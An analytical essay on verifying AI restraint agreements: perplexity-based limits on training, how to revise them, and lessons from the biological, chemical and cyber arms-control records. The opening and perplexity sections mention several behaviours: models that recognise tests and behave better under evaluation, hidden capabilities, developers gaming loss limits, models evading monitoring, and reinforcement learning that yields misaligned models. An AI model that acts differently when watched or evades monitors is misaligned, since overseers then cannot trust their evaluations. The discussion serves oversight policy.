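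*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage from November in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts further increases in "evaluation and training awareness", meaning that models will more often recognise when they are being tested or trained. Pachocki also expects the main current methods of checking a model's alignment, or whether it pursues the goals its developers intend, to work less and less well. These are only forecasts, but he sees unreleased models and has little commercial reason to make such predictions. The second prediction may matter as much as the first for an agreement, because if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its developer's evidence for loosening a limit will look too good.

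Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that auditors could give a model extra training to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden. This requires access to the model itself, which a government may be unwilling to grant to a rival's inspectors.

### Limits on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a proxy that lies between compute and tested capability. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. *Log-perplexity* is the average, over N tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

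log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token)

*Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural log of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens that actually occur. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers measure it after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and often call the result pretraining loss.

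In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Progress in prediction should therefore signal that new capabilities are coming, even when nobody knows what they will be. Pachocki published OpenAI's record and proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

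Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

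Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but listed three drawbacks of perplexity as a limit. One is that perplexity does not account for *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability.

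| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. OpenAI's longer record shows the same gap between the measure and capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity although they are almost three years apart.

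Kaplan also objects that a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks this would cost almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A very capable model could probably do without the letter Z, but if it gave Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite, and it would comply with any limit based on loss. An auditor would notice that, but might miss a subtler version, and might not be able to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick or an honest experiment.

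The remaining drawback is that companies under a pretraining limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models. Among those of equal perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of the whole group (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A perplexity limit would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' unpublished models. Ivanov is not sure that it does, especially since a real limit would drive developers to try harder at everything it leaves unrestricted.

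Comparing companies is a smaller problem. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim pointed out, and this lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token and the one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.77. Measuring per character on a shared text would remove the difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide such a text.

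They favour the limit despite its faults, provided that a reasonable third party administers it, because it would create a standard that companies could improve. That seems right for companies that already publish data and could admit auditors. The objection about gaming is much stronger between rival governments, since the easy tricks are visible mainly to someone who can read the training code. Kaplan's alternative would also require inside access, because auditors within the companies would check its figures. It would track loss, the capability of the finished model, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

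### Revising the line without opening a loophole

All of these lines need regular revision, and every revision is an opportunity to weaken them. The need can arise quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since then. A margin of 0.05 would have lasted more than two years at the old rate but lasts less than four months at the new one, so an annual review would come too late.

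Under a cap on perplexity, researchers can keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the parties later raise the cap, or one of them breaks it, models could improve very quickly. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and note that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. The longer a restraint agreement has lasted, therefore, the less time a violator may need to break out.

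Some rules would reduce these risks:

- Measure every change from the original limit and not from the last revision. A committee that may raise a limit by 25% at each review can raise it ninefold in ten reviews.
- Make tightening quick and loosening slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a fast procedure for technical changes, including changes to its schedules: if its executive council recommends one, it stands unless a member objects within 90 days. An AI agreement could reserve such a procedure for stricter limits, though a country that is behind might then try to use it to hold back the leader.
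- State in advance what would justify a higher limit. "Adequate safeguards" invites argument. Pachocki's example of a milestone, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, is closer to something that an outsider could check.
- Name the body that decides before there is a dispute, and keep the old limit in force until it has decided.
- Raise a limit in small stages, with a pause after each, so that stored progress does not arrive all at once.
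- Judge each training run by the limit in force when it took place. If a later revision can excuse an earlier violation, a party that expects one has every reason to start early.

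## What the biological and chemical weapons bans show

Two existing treaties ban weapons that states could easily hide. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes very similar obligations, and a permanent organisation checks whether its members comply. Comparing the two gives only a rough idea of what inspection adds, because chemical weapons are also easier to find. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight a battle, whereas a laboratory can grow a new stock of anthrax from a single vial.

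### A promise that nobody checks

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack, without asking any other country to do the same. Governments then negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. Its 189 members (as of May 2025) promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have.

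The treaty does not require members to declare their laboratories or admit foreign inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, and the Soviet Union was one of them. The only Article VI complaint so far came from Russia in 2022, when it accused the United States, without credible evidence, of supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine. The Council voted down Russia's proposed investigation.

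In 1986 members agreed to send each other yearly reports on their high-security laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. Nobody verifies these reports, and many members never send one. The Soviet Union sent them while hiding its weapons programme.

The UN Secretary-General has a separate power to investigate alleged uses of chemical or biological weapons. Any UN member may report one, and the Secretary-General can then send experts without the Security Council's permission. The General Assembly requested this mechanism in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it the next year. It relies on experts and laboratories that governments offer. It covers only use, so a state can make and store such weapons for decades without giving the Secretary-General grounds to investigate.

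### From breach to proof in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme when it signed the convention. In 1973 its leaders secretly approved a much larger one, and by 1974 they had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

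Distrust was part of the Soviet motive. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement. The United States had stopped, but Moscow had no way to check. If Soviet leaders sincerely doubted American compliance, the two countries were in something like a trust dilemma, and inspectors in America might have helped, but they would have made no difference if the leaders wanted the weapons regardless.

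American newspapers reported satellite photographs of suspicious Soviet plants as early as 1975. But a plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much the same from above as one that grows them for vaccines.

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died over the following weeks, and the KGB seized hospital records. When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals. This was a reasonable cover story, since anthrax occurs in livestock in the region and people can catch it by eating infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an airborne release. But Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, found the Soviet account plausible, and Soviet doctors were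 still presenting it to American scientists in 1988.

The victims' bodies provided better evidence, because inhaled spores damage the lymph nodes of the chest, while swallowed spores mainly damage the gut. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB. In 1993 they and their colleagues described 42 of the victims and concluded that these people had inhaled the spores.

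Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The hospital records were missing, so the researchers used a list of the dead, gravestones and interviews with families to find out where each victim had been during the day on 2 April. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city. Animals had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Bad meat would not have produced this pattern of deaths. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April and not on the days around it.

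Even so, this work did not prove a violation by itself. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. The convention allows small quantities for protective work, such as testing vaccines, and a defensive laboratory can also have an accident. The evidence of an offensive programme came from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the network. Alibek left for the United States in 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it and that the offensive programme had continued after the treaty took effect.

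| Date | Event | Time since the treaty took effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–74 | Soviet leaders approve the larger programme and set up Biopreparat | – |
| March 1975 | The treaty takes effect, so continuing the programme becomes a breach | 0 |
| September 1975 | The American press reports suspicious plants | 6 months |
| April 1979 | Anthrax escapes in Sverdlovsk | 4 years |
| March 1980 | Washington asks for an explanation and Moscow blames meat | 5 years |
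| October 1989 | Pasechnik defects | 14½ years |
| 1992 | Yeltsin admits the programme and the cause of the outbreak | 17 years |
| November 1994 | Meselson and colleagues publish their map of the victims | 19½ years |

Suspicion therefore arose quickly, but good evidence took another fourteen years. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, a party that cheats undetected for 14 of 20 years gets 62, slightly more than the 60 it would get by complying. The suspicion may even have helped the Soviet Union hide its work. According to Alibek, the army moved anthrax production from Sverdlovsk to a remote new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, after the accident.

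The treaty survived all this, largely because the breach did the United States little harm. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and no such attack came. Its payoff from complying alone was therefore close to the 3 for mutual restraint, rather than the 0 that the table gives a lone complier. It had no strong reason to resume its own programme and could wait seventeen years for an answer.

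The admission did not lead to full disclosure either. Russia, the United States and Britain agreed in September 1992 to visit each other's sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories and the visits ended within a few years. The US State Department has concluded in recent annual reports that Russia still has an offensive programme.

### Failed attempts to add inspectors

In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. Over four sessions in 1992 and 1993, the experts examined 21 measures. Some could work from a distance, such as satellite surveillance or reading a country's scientific publications. Others required access to a site, such as interviewing staff, auditing records and taking samples. For each measure, the experts asked whether it could tell forbidden work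 from permitted work, what it would cost and whether it would expose commercial secrets. They concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the convention, to varying degrees, by making members more confident in each other's compliance. That is a much weaker conclusion than saying inspectors could catch a determined cheat.

Members then held 24 negotiating sessions on a legally binding protocol between 1995 and 2001. The chairman's 210-page draft of March 2001 would have created an organisation to visit declared laboratories regularly and investigate suspicious ones. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft and the approach behind it, arguing that the protocol would not improve compliance and would put American security and commercial secrets at risk. The negotiations collapsed. Meselson was among those who criticised the decision.

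Both sides were partly right, because the protocol would have been more useful for investigating a specific suspicion than for finding out whether there was anything to suspect. Routine visits to declared laboratories would probably not have exposed Biopreparat, which could have shown its visitors vaccine production. When British and American experts toured four of its sites in January 1991, their hosts concealed equipment and denied any offensive purpose. But a right to investigate an outbreak promptly would have been useful in Sverdlovsk, where the pattern of deaths was strong evidence and the authorities had time to remove many of the records.

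Members tried again in December 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Compliance and verification are one of its seven subjects. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group finished its ninth session in August with five negotiating days left before it must report to a review conference in 2027. Delegates had made progress on a body to follow developments in science and technology, but remained far apart on controls over the transfer of biological materials. The group met again in Geneva in December, 33 years after the VEREX experts finished their study. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

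### How inspection works under the chemical ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Each member must declare any chemical weapons it has, the places where it made them and the civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set quantities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to compare these declarations with what they find. They check equipment and records, sometimes take samples, and watch members destroy their weapons. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemicals.

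Routine inspections start from what a state has declared. For everything else, any member may demand a *challenge inspection*, in which the OPCW inspects any place on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state may still protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or limiting which rooms the inspectors enter. It can also keep the inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

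No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection. One likely reason is that a failed accusation can hurt the accuser. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a site holds illegal weapons, but the accused state has a 50% chance of removing or hiding them before the inspectors get in. The inspection then has only a 40% chance of finding anything. If it finds nothing, the accuser should still think it 67% likely that the weapons were there, but other governments will see a false accusation. The accuser may also have revealed what its spies knew, and can expect a demand to inspect one of its own military bases in return.

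After almost thirty years without use, the right has probably lost some of its power to deter. A first request now would look extraordinarily hostile, so a cheat has less reason to expect one.

### Syria

Syria has been the chemical ban's hardest test. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. According to US intelligence, the attack killed more than 1,000 people (L'Orient Today, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*). Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility and blamed rebels. A team of UN experts was already in Damascus under the Secretary-General's mechanism, investigating earlier reports. Within four weeks it confirmed the use of sarin, but it had no authority to name the attacker.

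Facing American air strikes and pressure from Russia, Assad agreed to join the convention, which bound Syria from 14 October 2013. The government's first declaration listed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and, according to OPCW (2025), 46 facilities at 26 locations. Foreign ships had removed the chemicals by June 2014, during a civil war, and other members destroyed them. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. A special decision gave them stronger rights than usual by allowing them to visit any other place that a member linked to the programme.

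The inspectors soon found inconsistencies in Syria's declaration. From 2014 a special OPCW team compared it with samples, interviews and Syria's changing explanations, and raised 26 issues. Only seven had been resolved by May 2026, according to the OPCW's monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions, and the inspectors did not know where these were.

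Meanwhile the attacks continued. From 2014 Syrian helicopters dropped cylinders of chlorine, an industrial chemical that any country may own. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW body to identify those responsible. It blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, including the use of sarin that killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017, and Islamic State for others. Russia vetoed the extension of the body's mandate in late 2017.

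OPCW members, none of which has a veto, then voted in June 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its investigators have worked slowly. Their latest finding, summarised in OPCW's February 2026 report in the same series, concerns an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. They found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder near a cave system, injuring 35 people whom they could name. They published this more than nine years after the attack and more than a year after the Syrian government had fallen.

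The formal penalties were mild and probably mattered little to a government that had used sarin on its own citizens. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote and to hold office in the organisation, as the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025) recounts.

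Assad fell on 8 December 2024, and inspectors began visiting sites with the new government's help in March 2025. Other member states had reported more than 100 further sites that may have been involved in the programme. If all of them were, the 2013 declaration covered only about a fifth of the programme's sites.

Access did not guarantee results. In August 2025 former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW about a site near Aleppo with 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. Partly because of security problems, inspectors did not visit until late January 2026. By then the cylinders were gone and somebody had emptied more than a dozen large storage containers. Syrian officials said the cylinders had left the site on 24 December and had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard, where the inspectors saw fragments that may have come from them. The new government opened an investigation.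 The evidence is lost whatever the cause, which may have been carelessness or looting, since the new government had little obvious reason to protect Assad's secrets.

In May 2026, a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The aerial bombs matched those from attacks in March 2017, according to Sampson's *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). By June the new government had arranged 32 visits for inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages. That month it also declared another production facility and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, according to the transcript of a September Security Council meeting (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle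 East*, 2026).

In July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances", as Euronews reported in *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs. They identified more suspected equipment in early November, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

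Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said that the May discoveries confirmed what his staff had judged since 2014. In Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, he says Assad's government withheld information and tried "unsuccessfully" to mislead them. The government did fail to remove inspectors' suspicions, but it kept enough of its programme to go on using sarin, and inspectors did not find these weapons for more than twelve years. The munitions that Syria declared in June were also empty, so they show that Assad hid weapons but not how much agent he kept. France told the Security Council that the discovery was only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme. Russia accused the OPCW of assigning blame too quickly, so even weapons that inspectors could photograph and count did not persuade a government unwilling to accept the evidence.

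Inspection in Syria left far fewer weapons and much firmer grounds for suspicion than in the Soviet case. It did much less to speed up proof, which took about twelve and a half years in Syria and seventeen in the Soviet Union. In both countries, the decisive evidence came when insiders talked or the government changed. This also happened in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the chemical weapons ban in 2004 and declared a stockpile. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities declared mustard gas munitions that he had hidden.

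### What the chemical lists missed

Russia's declared stockpile of chemical weapons was the largest in the world, at about 40,000 tonnes. In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed all of it. Less than six months later, attackers in Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. The announcement was still accurate, because it covered only what Russia had declared. Russia denies having had a Novichok programme.

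Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet Novichok programme, revealed it in a Moscow newspaper in 1992, while governments were completing the convention. He published chemical structures for the agents in a book in 2008. Yet in 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers still said they had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed. The convention's listing of Novichoks took effect only in June 2020, 28 years after Mirzayanov's newspaper article.

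Governments that knew more had a reason to keep quiet, because adding a chemical to a public list reveals to every other state and terrorist group that it works. An AI agreement would have the same problem with dangerous training methods. If an annex describes a method precisely enough for inspectors to recognise it, others may also learn how to use it.

In August 2020, two months after the new list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not on it. OPCW laboratories found that the agent closely resembled the newly listed ones. It was still illegal as a weapon under the general-purpose criterion, but that rule helps more after an attack than before one. Britain was still responding to the Salisbury attack in July 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). That month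 it sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Novichok used in Salisbury and a different chemical that it believes killed Navalny in 2024.

### Why most states complied, and what would carry over to AI

Despite these violations, most members of both treaties seem to have kept their word. The simplest explanation is that they did not much want the weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that releases them. Gas does little to soldiers with good masks and suits. The historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020) that modern armies able to move fast and strike accurately gain more from ordinary explosives. Syria fits this account, because its weakened army used gas largely against unprotected people in towns it was struggling to retake. The Soviet Union fits it badly, because it had thousands of nuclear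 weapons and still built the largest biological programme in history.

Low military value is also the explanation that applies least well to AI. Governments expect advanced AI to make them richer and their armed forces stronger, and each expects to lose a great deal if only its rival has it. The United States could tolerate years of doubt about Soviet biological weapons because it did not need such weapons itself. Neither the United States nor China would as readily tolerate doubt about a secret AI programme that might give the other a decisive lead.

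A narrower ban, covering only a kind of system that governments believed nobody could control, might more closely resemble the ban on biological weapons. Governments would have the same reason to avoid building such a system as to avoid releasing a contagious disease. Some might still build it. Soviet scientists prepared smallpox for use in war even though an epidemic could have spread back to their own country.

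Fear of retaliation explains restraint in using these weapons better than restraint in owning them. Germany and Britain had large stocks of gas in the Second World War, but neither used them on the battlefield against the other. Many members of the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using such weapons, reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Governments that did use gas mostly used it on victims who could not retaliate in kind, as Italy did in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Assad did in Syria. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues instead that armies neglected gas because it did not suit their established ways of fighting. The two explanations are compatible, but neither fear of retaliation nor established ways of fighting would have stopped a government from secretly building a stockpile.

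For AI, retaliation could likewise deter some uses, such as an attack on a rival's power grid, if the victim can identify the attacker. It is much less suited to deterring development, because a state that has kept an AI agreement must restart its own programme before it can respond, and may be too far behind to catch up. A state with a stock of gas could retaliate within days.

Many people also regard these weapons as shameful. The biological convention describes their use as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", and no state now admits to having or wanting them. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that this stigma itself influences states and did not arise simply because gas was useless. Its effect is hard to measure. The Soviet and Syrian governments violated the bans, but both worked hard to hide it, and secrecy makes a programme more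 expensive and harder to test. Stigma may also lead insiders to disclose violations.

Training a large AI model carries no comparable taboo, and most people would see it as ordinary business. A taboo could more easily form around particular acts, such as using AI to design a plague or letting it launch nuclear weapons without human approval. Gas became notorious after soldiers saw what it did in the First World War, but an AI agreement meant to prevent the first catastrophe cannot wait for a catastrophe to create a taboo.

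The biological ban had no inspections, so inspection cannot explain why states kept it. Inspection probably did help the United States and Russia to destroy their chemical stockpiles over the same years, because each could rely on inspectors to confirm that the other was doing so. It could work similarly for AI where the parties declare physical things, such as data centres and the chips inside them. It would work less well for finished models, because an inspector who watches a developer delete a model does not know whether a copy exists elsewhere.

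Proving an AI violation years later would also be harder. Assad's bombs and rockets stayed in storage until a new government admitted inspectors, and the tissue from Sverdlovsk survived for fourteen years. A government expecting inspectors could erase a model and its training records in an afternoon, but it would still have to account for the chips and electricity it had used, and its engineers would remember what they had built.

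## What agreements on cyber operations show

Inspectors can count rockets and weigh nerve agent, but a cyber weapon consists mostly of code and skill. A government can easily copy the code, and its network defenders need many of the same tools for testing. States have therefore promised to limit what they do to each other's networks, but not the tools they hold. AI raises a similar choice between limiting the tools and limiting their use, because a finished model is also a file that its owner can copy and hide.

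### How long intruders go unnoticed

A promise of restraint is hard to enforce if the victim does not notice violations. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers break-ins that Mandiant, a Google company, investigated for its clients in 2025. The median time between entry and discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, it was 122 days. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign by hackers with suspected links to China who went unnoticed for 393 days on average. They had installed their software on network devices that ordinary security programs cannot monitor.

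Mandiant's caseload is not a random sample of intrusions. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to long-hidden cases that clients brought to it. Criminals who demand a ransom announce themselves, which lowers the overall median. The figures also leave out every intrusion that nobody has found. If investigators eventually find half of all espionage intrusions, a median of 122 days among those found would mean that only a quarter of all espionage intrusions are found within 122 days.

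Even after an intrusion is discovered, its start date can be impossible to recover. Many organisations keep network logs for 90 days, so if an intruder has been inside for a year, the logs of the break-in are gone. This is why Yoder and colleagues often could not establish how the hackers got in, and some of the intrusions may have lasted longer than they could document. Inspectors who found a finished AI model without its training records would have the same problem dating its training.

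### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks, including many in the US government. Intruders hid a backdoor, or secret entrance, in Orion updates, which SolarWinds then signed as genuine and sent to its customers.

| Date | Event | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Intruders are already inside SolarWinds' network | 23 months |
| October 2019 | An Orion release contains changes that test whether they can insert code | 14 months |
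| 20 February 2020 | They start inserting the backdoor | Nearly 10 months |
| March 2020 | SolarWinds signs the first update that contains it | About 9 months |
| June 2020 | They remove their code from SolarWinds' systems | 6 months |
| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the backdoor | – |

The detection lag was therefore 9, 14 or 23 months, depending on which act counts as the violation. Investigators also kept revising the dates. In January 2021 SolarWinds put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019. It dated the backdoor to February 2020, a month earlier than previous reports, as Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) noted. By May it had found that the intruders were already in its systems nine months before their test, according to TechTarget.

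The discovery owed a lot to luck. The security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, was investigating the theft of its own hacking tools when it traced the break-in to an Orion update. It published the finding in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). The US government formally blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service in April 2021. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, dates the breach to as early as January 2019, 27 months before that announcement. Russia denied involvement. Even after the US blamed Russia, it was hard to say which promise Russia had broken, because the intruders mainly stole information and no international agreement forbids governments to spy on each other.

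### Proving who did it

Investigators identify hackers by gathering small clues, such as the language settings in their software, the hours they work and the tools they reuse. FireEye acknowledged in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that it never had a "smoking gun", and that hackers can plant such clues to frame someone else. They can also route an attack through hijacked computers in another country. An attack's apparent origin in a state's territory may therefore not be enough to blame that state, as government experts agreed in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). They added that accusations against states "should be substantiated".

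A government's best evidence is often the most damaging for it to publish, because publication can reveal the source. The newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence officers had broken into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, in 2014 and taken control of a security camera near its office, which let them watch the hackers come to work. Publishing those pictures at the time would have been persuasive, but it would also have prompted the Russians to check their cameras. The Dutch had reportedly lost their view by the time Mandiant attributed the SolarWinds operation to the same group. Governments with such secret evidence usually announce a conclusion and withhold much of the proof, so an accused state can dismiss the charge as baseless.

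### The 2015 promise on commercial theft

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an understanding that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (quoted in Conventus Law, 2015). The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Officials would meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well they did so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. The understanding did not make anyone responsible for deciding whether a theft had occurred.

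Obama said at the announcement that the United States did not engage in economic espionage for commercial gain. By that account, the United States gave up nothing, so it could not threaten to resume such espionage if China cheated. It relied on other penalties. In May 2014 it had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and in the weeks before Xi's visit officials indicated that they were preparing sanctions.

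To establish a violation, the United States would have to show that hackers took commercial secrets, that the Chinese government directed or knowingly supported them, and that the purpose was to help companies compete. FireEye's investigators struggled to establish the last two. The groups they tracked included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and the investigators often could not tell how far the state directed them. From August 2015 to March 2016, one group collected files on navigational software at an American technology company. An army or a manufacturer could use such software, and FireEye could not see what happened to stolen data.

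### Why the intrusions fell

FireEye's 2016 report is the main public evidence on whether China complied. It covers 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or supported Chinese interests. Of these, 182 hit organisations in the United States. FireEye recorded more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) cited security executives and government advisers who thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

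But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. There was another drop shortly before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought China might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. Several explanations fit the overall pattern:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement | Recorded intrusions stayed low afterwards | The fall was already under way |
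| American penalties | The charges against army officers came just before the fall began | The threat of sanctions came only in 2015 |
| Chinese military reform | Xi was centralising control of hacking and punishing private use of state resources | The main reorganisation came at the end of 2015 |
| Better concealment | One group replaced its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014 | FireEye saw no coordinated change of methods |

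FireEye credited military reform, public exposure and American pressure, and treated the agreement as one event in a longer change. The company had an interest in crediting public exposure, since its own 2013 report on a Chinese army unit was the most famous example. NDTV reported in *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US* (2016) that a senior American official was not yet ready to declare that China was fully complying.

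The counts don't show which of these explanations is right, because they depend on both how many intrusions took place and how many FireEye noticed. Suppose Chinese groups were active in 100 networks in April 2014 and FireEye saw 70 of them. Five sightings two years later could mean about 7 intrusions if FireEye still saw 70% of them, 50 if it saw 10%, or 100 if it saw 5%. The counts for the most recent months were also incomplete. The blog emptywheel (2016) pointed out that the numbers might rise as companies called in FireEye about break-ins that had started months or years earlier.

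Even a perfect count of intrusions would not show how many violated the agreement, because the agreement allowed China to steal military secrets. A month with 20 intrusions, all for military purposes, would have involved no violations. FireEye's graph combined intrusions of all motives and in all countries, and separate figures would have been more informative. If commercial theft from American companies had dropped after September 2015 while military spying continued, the agreement would be the most likely cause.

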